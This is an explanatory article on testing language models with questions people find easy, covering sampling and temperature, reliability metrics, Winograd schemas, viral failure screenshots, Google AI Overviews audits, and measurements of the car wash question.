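# Testing Language Models on Questions That People Find Easy

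## What is a human-easy question, and why test models on one?

A human-easy question is one that most adults answer correctly without special knowledge or tools. Researchers test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, on these questions because models that solve expert problems in mathematics and science still get some easy questions wrong. This testing is part of AI evaluation, the study of what models can do and how reliably they do it.

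The computer scientist Hector Levesque published a well-known example in 2011. It gives the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large" and asks which of the two is too large. Most readers pick the trophy without noticing that "it" could also refer to the suitcase. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) note in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* that articles on AI have cited the sentence hundreds of times. A newer example, from Google DeepMind's test *Humanity's First Exam*, shows a picture and asks, "How many coffee mugs in the forefront do not have steam rising from them?" The answer is 4. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) report that several models from different companies get it wrong.

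Whether a question is easy depends on who answers it. Kocijan and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader must work out who is hurt. Someone who knows what an American degree costs can answer after a moment's thought, but someone in a country where college is nearly free may need longer. A riddle that most people get wrong does not count as human-easy, even if it is short.

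### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and computes a probability for every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. To produce an answer, the software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the model generates an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

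P(answer | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × p(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Since every step is a draw, the same prompt can lead to different answers. Early draws strongly affect the answer because each later token depends on the text so far. If a model writes "there are five mugs" in its first sentence, the rest of the answer will usually be consistent with that count.

A *run* is one answer by a model to one prompt, generated independently of its earlier answers. In papers, it is also called a "sample" or "rollout". Asking again in the same chat does not count as a new run, because the earlier answer is now part of the prompt.

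*Temperature* is the setting that controls how much chance enters each draw. The network gives every token i a score zᵢ, and the software turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is the temperature. Suppose that, at the point where the number of mugs has to appear, "4" has a score of 2, "5" has a score of 1 and nothing else comes close. At a temperature of 1 the model writes "4" on about 73% of runs. At 0.5 the share rises to 88%, and at 2 it falls to 62%. As T approaches zero the share approaches 100%, and software treats a temperature of exactly zero as an instruction to take the top-scoring token every time. Low temperature makes answers more uniform, which is a different thing from making them right: had "5" scored higher, a temperature of zero would have produced the wrong count on every run.

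In practice, answers can differ even at temperature zero. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A provider's servers process many customers' prompts together, and the number of prompts in a batch can change the order of the additions. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then change too. Kelly and colleagues left temperature at each provider's default and collected six runs per question, so their results include the variation that a customer gets with the default settings.

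Another setting, *reasoning effort*, controls how much reasoning text a model generates before it answers. On the elementary questions of Humanity's First Exam, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon generated an average of 6,616 tokens of reasoning at high effort and 29 at low effort. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort on the firm's composite index of mostly professional and scientific tasks, with maximum effort costing about ten times as much per task. The claim "Claude Opus 5.5 gets this question wrong" is therefore incomplete without the effort level, and a free chatbot may well run at a lower level than the one used for published scores.

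### The best a model can do, and what it does every time

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions, with known answers and a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models. Benchmark makers have mostly aimed for difficult questions because models keep improving. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the leading models all score too near the top for it to distinguish them. This happened to MMLU, a broad set of academic questions on which models had passed 90% by the start of 2025, and to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped from its index in September 2026.

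*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to stay ahead of the models. It contains 2,500 questions at the frontier of expert knowledge. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions wrote the questions, and about 80% require an exact answer rather than a choice from options. The organisers used *adversarial filtering*, which means they kept only questions that chosen models had answered wrongly. According to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*, the models answered 13,000 of 70,000 candidate questions wrongly, and expert review cut those to 3,000 for the launch. The set later shrank to 2,500.

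The first scores were very low, 3.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 9.1% for its o1, partly because of that filter. The developers expected models to pass 50% by late 2025, which proved somewhat early. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a February paper on another reasoning test, put the top score on the public leaderboard at about 38%. By October 2026, Artificial Analysis reported 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 64% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. Scores on the refined and original sets are not exactly comparable, but the upward trend is clear. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half and lower on the knowledge half.

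A score like this measures how hard a problem a model can solve, but gives little evidence of whether the model will get a simple thing right every time. Kelly and colleagues call these the ceiling and the floor of ability. Evaluators measure the ceiling with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs is correct, and the floor with pass^k, the chance that all of them are. Which one matters depends on the use. A mathematician who can check a proof needs only one good attempt in ten. But if a company has a model read a thousand delivery forms a day and nobody checks the results, a 2% failure rate produces about twenty wrong entries a day.

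Human-easy questions are suited to measuring the floor because a wrong answer has few possible explanations. A model that misses a question about hummingbird anatomy may lack the fact, but one that miscounts four mugs on one run and counts them correctly on the next can count to four. Anyone can also check the answers. However, Humanity's First Exam filtered its questions adversarially, as Humanity's Last Exam had, so neither score estimates how often a model errs on the questions people ordinarily ask.

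### The jagged frontier and Moravec's paradox

Success on hard tasks is decent evidence that a person can do easy ones, such as counting mugs, but it is much weaker evidence for a language model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9. During testing before release, the model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. When Kelly and colleagues ran the same model on Humanity's First Exam, it got some elementary questions about pictures wrong.

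This uneven profile is usually called the "jagged frontier", a term that goes back to a 2023 working paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reported a field experiment with management consultants. According to the summary in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), access to AI substantially improved the consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, called the same unevenness "jagged intelligence" in July 2024. Human-easy questions extend the idea from professional work, where a wrong answer can be hard to spot, to tasks where anyone can see the error.

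Gans, an economist, offers a model of why average scores understate the problem. He compares the tasks a model has mastered to the pylons of a bridge, joined by planks that sag more the longer they are. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. In this model, users encounter weak areas more often than an average over areas suggests. Doubling the number of pylons halves every span but leaves the proportions unchanged, which would explain why surprising failures persist while headline scores rise.

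The arithmetic assumes that the evaluator counts each span once, while users' tasks fall evenly along the whole bridge. If evaluators drew questions at random from what users ask, they would get 6.8 metres and have nothing to correct. People who build sets of human-easy questions look for the long spans instead, and finding one doesn't show how often users' tasks fall on it.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar observation in the 1980s, now known as Moravec's paradox. He remarked that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests far more readily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. The common explanation is that perception and movement evolved over a very long time, so people find them effortless and underrate their difficulty, whereas formal reasoning is recent and feels hard. According to The Decoder, Karpathy saw the first results on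 Humanity's Last Exam as a new version of the paradox, because the systems excel at complex rule-bound tasks but stumble on simple problems. The paradox fits questions about images more closely than text questions such as the trophy and the suitcase, which don't involve vision.

Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the 2023 paper, tried Claude Fable 5.2 before its release and wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that its jaggedness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". He thinks the remaining weakness is in taste and judgment. When asked for an engaging website on a famously hard literature course, the model first built one that was accurate but joyless, and did not notice the problem. This is one experienced user's impression of a few large projects. It is compatible with the failures that Kelly and colleagues counted, because simple errors can be rare enough that a heavy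 user does not notice them, yet researchers can still find them reliably when they search.

### Easy questions as tests, from 1972 to today

The trophy question is a *Winograd schema*, named after a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. In one, city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence; in the other, because "they" advocated violence. Changing that one verb makes "they" refer to the demonstrators instead of the councilmen. It seemed reasonable to suppose that a program could tell which group was meant only if it knew something about councils and protests.

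Levesque turned the idea into a test, the Winograd Schema Challenge. Each schema is a pair of sentences that are identical except for a word or two, and the change alters which noun a pronoun refers to. Levesque excluded pairs that a program could solve just by knowing what kind of thing each noun is. In one such pair, women stop taking pills because "they" are either pregnant or carcinogenic, and pills cannot be pregnant. He also excluded pairs that a program could solve by simple word association, such as linking "fast" with "racecar" when a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast. The program then received one sentence of each pair, chosen at random. A rule such as "pick the noun mentioned last" works for one sentence of a pair and fails for the other, so it scores 50% on average, the same as guessing. People should score close to 100%.

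The test remained hard for models for some years. At a competition in 2016 no system did much better than chance, and *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) puts the first better-than-chance accuracy, in 2018, at 57.1%. Kocijan and colleagues list accuracies of 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% that November, both on a standard set of 273 sentences. Ed Hovy, a language researcher, had predicted in 2011 that a smart graduate student could probably crack the challenge, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the May system.

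Solving Winograd schemas did not prove that a system had common sense. This conclusion carries weight because Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped create the challenge, were among the people who reached it. The successful systems had learned from vast amounts of text and then trained further on problems of the same kind. The rule against word association had also proved nearly impossible to enforce, since nobody could say which body of text should decide whether two words "tend to" occur together. In a February 2011 email, Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis that he expected the challenge to produce clever techniques for the narrow puzzle but no progress on understanding. As far as the team knew, nobody had tested the premise that readers never notice the ambiguity.

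The test was also too small to rank strong systems with any confidence. A system that scores 90% on 273 sentences makes only about 27 errors, so one or two faulty questions among them matter. Replacements came slowly because Davis could write only about three schemas an hour. The published questions were on the web, where later models could pick them up in training. Davis kept another 60 unpublished.

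Larger commonsense benchmarks followed around 2019. WinoGrande used crowd workers to scale up the Winograd format, CommonsenseQA asked multiple-choice questions about everyday things, and HellaSwag asked for the most likely continuation of a short scene. Their larger size helped for a while, but by 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 did about as well as people on HellaSwag, so that set too could do little to distinguish the best models.

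Newer tests such as SimpleBench (2024) and Humanity's First Exam (2026) still use questions that ordinary people can answer. Humanity's First Exam adds repeated runs and reworded versions of each question, which can reveal that a model is right most of the time but not always. Its makers have not published most of the questions. Kelly and colleagues do not expect even this test to remain useful. They recommend refreshing such tests continually because what counts as a basic skill rises as models improve, and they think it will eventually include mathematics and programming problems that most people cannot do.

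## What does one screenshot of a failure show?

In *LLMs are still surprisingly bad at some simple tasks*, Eden (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude which top-level domains (the endings of web addresses, such as ".com") have the same name as an HTML element, one of the building blocks of a web page. ChatGPT's list included ".code", which is not a real top-level domain. Gemini mostly listed HTML elements that match no domain. Claude found seven matches and missed a dozen more.

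Eden linked to the three conversations, so readers can check that they are genuine. The conversations show that each chatbot could get this question wrong in September 2025, which is useful to anyone who had assumed otherwise. The title makes a stronger claim, because being bad at a task means failing at it often, and one answer from each chatbot is weak evidence of that. A screenshot on social media is weaker still, because people see it only if somebody chose to post it.

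### Why rare failures go public too

Suppose a model gets a question wrong on 1 run in 1,000, and 100,000 people ask it once each. About 100 will get a wrong answer. The chance that nobody does is 0.999^100,000, or roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If the failure rate were 50%, about 50,000 people would get a wrong answer, and at least one failure would again be practically certain. A screenshot of one failure is therefore almost as likely at the low rate as at the high one, so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart.

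Most people who see a failure don't post it, but even if only 1 in 20 does, the 100 failures expected at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about five posts, with a 99% chance of at least one. The number of posts is more informative than the existence of one, since 50,000 failures should lead to many more posts than 100 failures would. But readers rarely know how many people asked the question, so they can't tell whether a large number of posts comes from a high failure rate or from many people trying it.

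One failure means much more when nobody has selected it. Say a tester decides in advance to ask a question once and publish whatever comes back, and the answer is wrong. If the failure rate were below 5%, this result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. Statisticians call 5% the one-sided 95% lower bound on the rate. If N people ask and the public hears only that somebody got a wrong answer, the bound comes from the chance of at least one failure in N runs:

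lower bound = 1 − 0.95^(1/N)

If a screenshot shows the only run, the 95% lower confidence bound on the model's failure rate is 5%. If a user tries 20 times and posts a failure without mentioning the other attempts, the bound is 0.26%. If 100,000 people each try once and one posts a failure, it is about 1 in 2 million. The screenshot may look the same in all three cases.

People select which questions to post, as well as which runs. A user might try fifty riddles and post the only one the model failed. That failure may be consistent, in which case anyone who repeats the riddle will see it too. But readers don't see the other forty-nine riddles, so they can't tell from the screenshot how often the model fails on riddles in general.

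People often reply to a screenshot with "it worked for me", which has the same defect. If a model fails 90% of the time and 100,000 people ask it the question, about 10,000 will still get a correct answer, and any of them can post it as a rebuttal. Even a single success that nobody selected puts an upper bound of only 95% on the failure rate.

### What the picture leaves out

A screenshot usually shows a question and an answer without the conditions that produced them. A label such as "ChatGPT" may not identify the model version, and the reasoning effort is often missing. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* discusses a question that spread in February 2026, which asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. In it, IBM scientist Chris Hay says that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. If Hay is right, two people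 could post genuine screenshots of the same chatbot giving different answers because their settings differed.

The screenshot may also leave out earlier conversation, such as an instruction to answer in one word or to play a character who is always wrong. It almost never shows the number of attempts. Eden's links show the earlier conversation, but not the model versions, settings or number of attempts.

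### The dispute over GPT-3 in 2020

People argued about these problems well before chatbots became popular. OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in May 2020. Unlike a chatbot, GPT-3 continued whatever text it received. That August, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who helped create the Winograd Schema Challenge, published *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review, with six prompts that GPT-3 continued badly. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 has a lawyer with stained trousers wear a bathing suit to court. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had "only the dimmest sense" of what its words mean.

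Marcus and Davis (2020) also released their complete record, which gives a different impression. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists 157 tests, of which they scored 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. The 45% success rate is not an estimate of how GPT-3 did on commonsense prompts, because they had first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped every prompt that the game handled reasonably. They didn't count the dropped prompts, and they call the totals "essentially meaningless".

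The record includes only prompts that had failed in the game, yet GPT-3 itself handled many of them, so the failures did not always transfer. GPT-3's output also depended on its settings. One prompt describes a child whose mother was in Barcelona and whose father was in Tokyo at the time of the birth. GPT-3 placed the birth in Barcelona at temperature zero and in Tokyo at 0.7, so a screenshot of either continuation would have misrepresented the model.

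Some of the scoring was also debatable. In one prompt, a diner has no spoon and tries to drink soup with a pair of eyeglasses. GPT-3 continued the story by having the diner ask a neighbor to share a spoon, and Marcus and Davis scored this as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. But the prompt was already odd, so an odd continuation is not clearly a mistake. Questions with one correct answer avoid this problem.

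Supporters of GPT-3 replied that a correct answer under some wording proves that the model has the relevant knowledge, but a wrong answer doesn't prove that it lacks the knowledge, because the prompt may have been poor. Sabeti's *GPT-3*, an essay on writing fiction with the model, says that a failure "only proves that your prompt didn't work". The forum post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* describes a retest of examples from Marcus inside an invented conversation with Stephen Hawking, whom the prompt introduces as someone who answers clearly and correctly. GPT-3 handled all of them, and the post credits the writer Gwern with an earlier and more thorough retest that had the same result.

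Marcus and Davis had expected this reply. Their article shows that GPT-3 gets the grape juice question right if the prompt first explains that some mixtures are dangerous and others are fine, and then offers two options. They objected that nobody can know in advance which wording will work.

The claim about presence and absence is sound if the question is whether a model can ever do something, which pass@k measures. One correct answer is enough to show that it can, provided that guessing can't explain the answer. The reworded grape juice question is therefore weak evidence, because a guess between two options is right half the time. Marcus and Davis were mostly concerned with whether a user can trust the model, which is closer to what pass^k measures. Their objection holds for that question, because a user who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which wording will produce it.

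Both sides also claimed too much. Marcus and Davis wrote that GPT-3 learns correlations between words "and nothing more", but failures they had gone looking for do not establish that. The reply, taken strictly, makes it impossible to show that any model lacks any ability, since a tester can always try another wording. A tester can avoid this by choosing the wordings and the number of runs beforehand and reporting how many runs failed.

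The argument resumed in 2022, when the blogger Scott Alexander ran six of the failed prompts on a newer version of GPT-3. Four answers were correct, one was questionable and one was wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that someone who retests only past failures can find improvement but never deterioration. Even an unchanged model would probably have seemed to improve, because some of the original failures were intermittent.

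Davis and Marcus then reran the whole set, now 80 prompts, and scored 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. They found the new version much less prone to bizarre answers. But on their strict scale, the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%, a gap that chance could easily produce with so few prompts. In one prompt, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-3 had correctly completed it with "seven" in 2020, but now completed it with "5". On the grape juice prompt, Alexander had received a clearly correct continuation, while Davis and Marcus received one they marked as flawed because it warned that the drink would not taste great.

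Davis was open about selecting results in other work too. *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022) describes its results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and notes that Davis left out about ten correct answers to one story. Two sentences like these give readers most of the information missing from a screenshot.

### Old failures and new models

Even a real and frequent failure can mislead people who attribute it to the wrong model. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, uses "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems seem less capable than they are. For example, papers from 2020 cited a 2017 result as a weakness of "current deep learning systems", although a newer model had cut the error by about half by 2019. In the 2017 study, Robin Jia and Percy Liang added text to reading passages in a way that fooled the leading systems but not people. The best system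 in that study scored 39 out of 100 on the harder version of the test, and the newer model scored 69.

Bowman also randomly sampled ten 2021 conference papers that analyzed language models. None covered a model released after summer 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. Testing only older models can reverse the conclusion. With only a few examples to learn from, BERT did slightly worse than chance on a set of Winograd schemas, while DeBERTa, a later model that researchers could have tested with nearly the same code, reached 96%.

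Bowman also warns about adversarially filtered test sets. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a set of its own mistakes. So will a careful person wherever the marking involves judgment, because everyone sometimes disagrees with the majority. Bowman therefore calls absolute scores on such sets "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". A gallery of screenshots of ChatGPT's failures is such a test set, and ChatGPT scores zero on it because only failures were included.

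To prevent such misreadings, Bowman asks anyone who describes a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was deliberately designed to trick it or a similar model. He asks this only about failures, because developers try to carry successes over to the next model and have no reason to preserve failures. But successes can disappear too, as the frogs on the log show. Bowman worries that a company that sees a system work well every day will stop listening to critics who call it useless, even when they warn about real harms.

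Viral failures may go out of date especially fast. In IBM's article, the researcher Marina Danilevsky says that models no longer fail the car wash question because they have learned it from Reddit. Danilevsky says the same about a riddle that describes an upside-down cup as having a sealed top and an open bottom, but reports no test of this explanation. If it is correct, a model might pass the famous question and still fail a similar one that nobody has posted.

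### Google's answer to viral errors

Companies can respond to anecdotes by citing a rate, as Google did in May 2024. It had just extended AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, to everyone in the United States. Users soon shared summaries that recommended eating rocks or using glue to keep cheese on a pizza. In a post that month, *AI Overviews*, Google traced the advice about rocks to a satirical article and the advice about glue to a discussion forum.

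The post makes a fair point about how the questions were selected. Practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so few serious pages covered the subject. Google also reported that many screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous advice about smoking in pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars, and encouraged people to run the searches themselves. A fake screenshot doesn't even show that a failure can happen. But getting a good answer from a later search doesn't prove that a screenshot is fake, particularly since Google had made more than a dozen changes to the system in the meantime.

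Google reported less than one content policy violation per 7 million unique queries on which an AI Overview appeared. Google defined a violation as content that is "potentially harmful, obscene, or otherwise violative", so an ordinary wrong answer, such as an incorrect date, does not count. Because the figure is based on unique queries, a query that a million people type counts once. Google gave no number for accuracy and said only that AI Overviews were "on par" with featured snippets, the older boxes that quote a web page above the search results.

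Later audits measured accuracy and consistency directly. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real searches about baby care and pregnancy. When an overview and a snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent with each other 33% of the time. This makes matching the accuracy of snippets a less reassuring standard, though it doesn't show which of the two was wrong.

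The AI company Oumi measured the accuracy of Google's AI Overviews at the request of the New York Times. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi ran 4,326 searches and found 85% of overviews correct when they used Google's Gemini 2 model and 91% after the switch to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that OpenAI built. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports Google's objections that people don't search for such things and that some of the set's official answers are wrong. Oumi replied that Gemini models' scores differ by only about three percentage points on a version of the set that Google had checked. This addresses the objection about wrong answers, but doesn't show how often overviews err on everyday searches.

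This gap affects the most quoted number from the study. The New York Times, in a passage reproduced in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?*, multiplied the error rate by Google's five trillion searches a year to get tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This estimate assumes that every search produces an overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as SimpleQA questions. But even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, there would be about half a million wrong answers an hour, enough to produce many screenshots of failures. AI Overviews had 2.5 billion monthly users by October 2026, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026).

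Oumi also measured how well the cited sources support the overviews, and Webb reports that 33% of individual claims lacked support. But the company checked claims only against the passages that Google's links highlight, and a claim can have support elsewhere on the same page. An unsupported claim may also be true, so the 33% is not an error rate.

Google's figure of 1 in 7 million counts policy violations, which none of these results measure, so they don't contradict it. But a reader who took it for an error rate would be badly misled, because Oumi found errors on roughly 1 in 11 of the hard questions it tested.

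### Answers that change from day to day

In 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact tested AI models in a way that avoids selecting for failures. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks, or about 70 times per model for each question. They marked several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Some questions were simple and factual, but others concerned contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers, so not all count as human-easy.

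Many of the answers were accurate and reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation around the more sensitive questions. The recurring errors were presenting outdated facts as current and treating rules for one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases a chatbot clearly gave inconsistent answers, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

A wrong answer on Sunday and a right one on Monday may be due to chance or to an overnight update by the company. An unchanged model that fails a question 50% of the time will give a wrong answer followed by a right one on a quarter of all pairs of consecutive days. A tester needs several runs on each day to distinguish an update from chance.

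## What happened when the car wash question was measured?

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user named Kévin reported asking four AI assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to get his car washed. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there to be washed. The post soon reached the discussion site Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments, as Jo reports in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026).

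The question gives the distance, which suggests walking, but doesn't state the fact that decides the answer, which is that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. Such an unstated fact is a *hidden constraint*. Some people thought it unfair to leave it out, and IBM quotes one who called the question a "stupid and unclear example". The car could already be at the car wash, but then the user would need a second car to drive there, which is a strange thing to assume.

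### One run per model, then ten

Four days after the post, the software company Opper published a larger test, which Wunderlich describes in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. The test put the question to 53 models with no other instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and write a reason, with all other settings left at the providers' defaults. On the first run, 11 models chose to drive and 42 chose to walk.

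Wunderlich then ran every model ten more times. Five were right on all ten runs and 33 were wrong on all ten. The other 15 were right on some runs and wrong on others.

Only five of the 11 models that had passed at first were right on all 10 runs: Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). GLM-5 and Grok 4.1 Reasoning were right on 8 runs, GPT-5 on 7, Kimi K2.5 on 5, Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 4 and Perplexity's Sonar on none. GLM-4.7, which had answered wrongly on the first run, was right on 6 of 10.

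Sonar's first answer was correct for a bad reason. Its argument was that walking burns calories, that producing food to replace them causes pollution, and that driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. The next ten runs produced the same argument but the opposite answer, to walk. A score that counts only the final word gives Sonar full credit for the first answer, although the argument had nothing to do with getting the car to the car wash.

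Average accuracy barely changed when each model answered the question ten times. The models were right in 106 of 530 runs, or 20%, compared with 11 of 53, or 21%, on the first run. Wunderlich writes that the results "got worse" with ten runs, but the number of models that passed fell from 11 to 5 because passing now meant being right ten times in a row.

The first run separated strong models from weak ones well at the group level. The 11 models that passed it were right on 75% of their later runs, and the other 42 were right on 6%. The first run was much less reliable for judging any single model, as the results for Sonar and GLM-4.7 show.

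Sonar, one of the 33 models that scored zero, had given the correct answer on the first run. Wunderlich's conclusion that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to these models is therefore too strong. Ten wrong answers in a row are good evidence of a high failure rate, but they can't show that it is 100%.

Some models mentioned the car and still gave the wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it, though the car would still be at home.

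### Changing the wording and the settings

Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times with the distance changed to 100 metres. It was wrong every time, consistent with its score of 0 out of 10 in Opper's test. Jo then asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, and the model corrected itself in 19 of the 20 runs. Jo acknowledges that the follow-up gives a large hint, but the result suggests that the model had already learned that a car wash needs a car.

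Jo also found that added instructions could raise accuracy from 0% to 100%. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy also ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the surrounding prompt.

Marking the answers was difficult. Jo's first program searched for the words "walk" and "drive", but most answers discussed both, so it classed them as ambiguous and every condition scored 0%. The second program searched for recommendations such as "should drive", after removing the asterisks that Claude uses for bold type, which broke up these phrases. Opper avoided the problem by making each model choose one of two words, but people don't usually ask for advice that way.

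Christopher Horrocks tested the chat apps that ordinary people use. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (2026) reports 89 single answers, collected between March 22 and May 3, of which 34 were wrong. His version of the question says only that the car is dirty and that the car wash is 100 feet away, so a model also has to infer that the user wants to wash the car. For each run, he opened a new chat, recorded the first answer and deleted the conversation, according to the method page of *The Carwash Test*.

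With reasoning switched off, ChatGPT gave the same wrong answer, word for word, under four model names from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. Horrocks takes this as a sign that the four share one way of producing the answer. If so, their results are closer to one observation than to four. Counts of how many models fail a question generally have this problem, since models from one company often have much in common.

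Horrocks also compared DeepSeek R1's answer in April, which was to walk, with its answer in May, which was to drive. He attributes the difference to an update by the company. The model may well have changed, but it was run only once on each date, so an intermittent failure would explain the difference equally well.

### How much does the distance matter?

A model can recommend driving because the car has to be at the car wash, or because the model leans towards driving for some other reason. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to distinguish these two reasons. They began with seven models whose weights anyone can download, so they could read the probability of each answer instead of estimating it from repeated runs.

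They gave each model the question, added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word:

s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

At a score of 0, "walk" and "drive" are equally likely. At +4.9, "walk" is about 134 times as likely as "drive". A negative score means "drive" is more likely.

They calculated this score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, for both the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop. For the coffee shop, a sensible score starts above zero and drops below it as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be below zero at every distance, because the car has to be there.

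In all seven models, the car wash score fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee score. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97. The car wash curve had a similar shape but sat lower on the graph:

s(car wash, distance) ≈ s(coffee, distance) + δ

The average shift δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1 across models. For Qwen3-32B it was −2.9, so needing the car divided the odds in favour of walking by about 18. But at 10 metres the odds in favour of walking were more than 4,000 to 1 for coffee, so the model still strongly favoured walking for the car wash. It switched to driving at about 5 kilometres for coffee and 2 kilometres for the car wash.

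If the model's answer depended only on the need for the car, distance would make no difference and the car wash curve would be flat. A curve that moves down but keeps its shape means that the answer still depends on distance as before, with the need for the car as one more input. A strong enough preference for walking can outweigh that need. Qwen3-32B correctly recommends driving to a car wash 2 kilometres away, but the distance is the deciding factor.

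Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the 100-metre question. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving in all six, but its car wash score also fell with distance. It was right because it had little preference for walking to begin with. Even for coffee 10 metres away, its score was only +0.9, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to put its car wash score below zero at every distance.

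The correlations alone are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate to some degree. The shift also varied quite a bit. For Qwen3-4B, it was −13.9 at 10 metres, compared with an average of −10.1. The more important evidence is that the car wash score depends on distance at all.

The scores also reflect immediate answers, because the models generated no reasoning before "walk" or "drive". This may partly explain why GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that succeeded here, was right in only 1 of 10 runs in Opper's test, although the wording and distance also differed.

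One input can decide a model's answer even when other inputs still matter. Li and colleagues varied the price of a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, and five of six models chose the suitable shop at every price. These models may give too little weight to the need for the car but enough to other practical requirements.

### Which hidden constraints cause the most failures?

To find out how common the problem is, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB, a set of 500 prompts. A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as walking when the destination is close. In the 142 main questions, a rule of thumb points to one option but a hidden constraint requires the other. The rest are variants and control questions. The researchers ran each prompt ten times on 14 models, which generated open-ended answers.

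On the main questions, the models were right on 84.2% of runs on average. Accuracy depended strongly on the type of constraint:

| Type of constraint | Example of what the tempting option overlooks | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedural | The shop is closed at that hour | 81.7% |
| Scope | The gas station doesn't repair tires | 83.9% |
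| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa home | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tire isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

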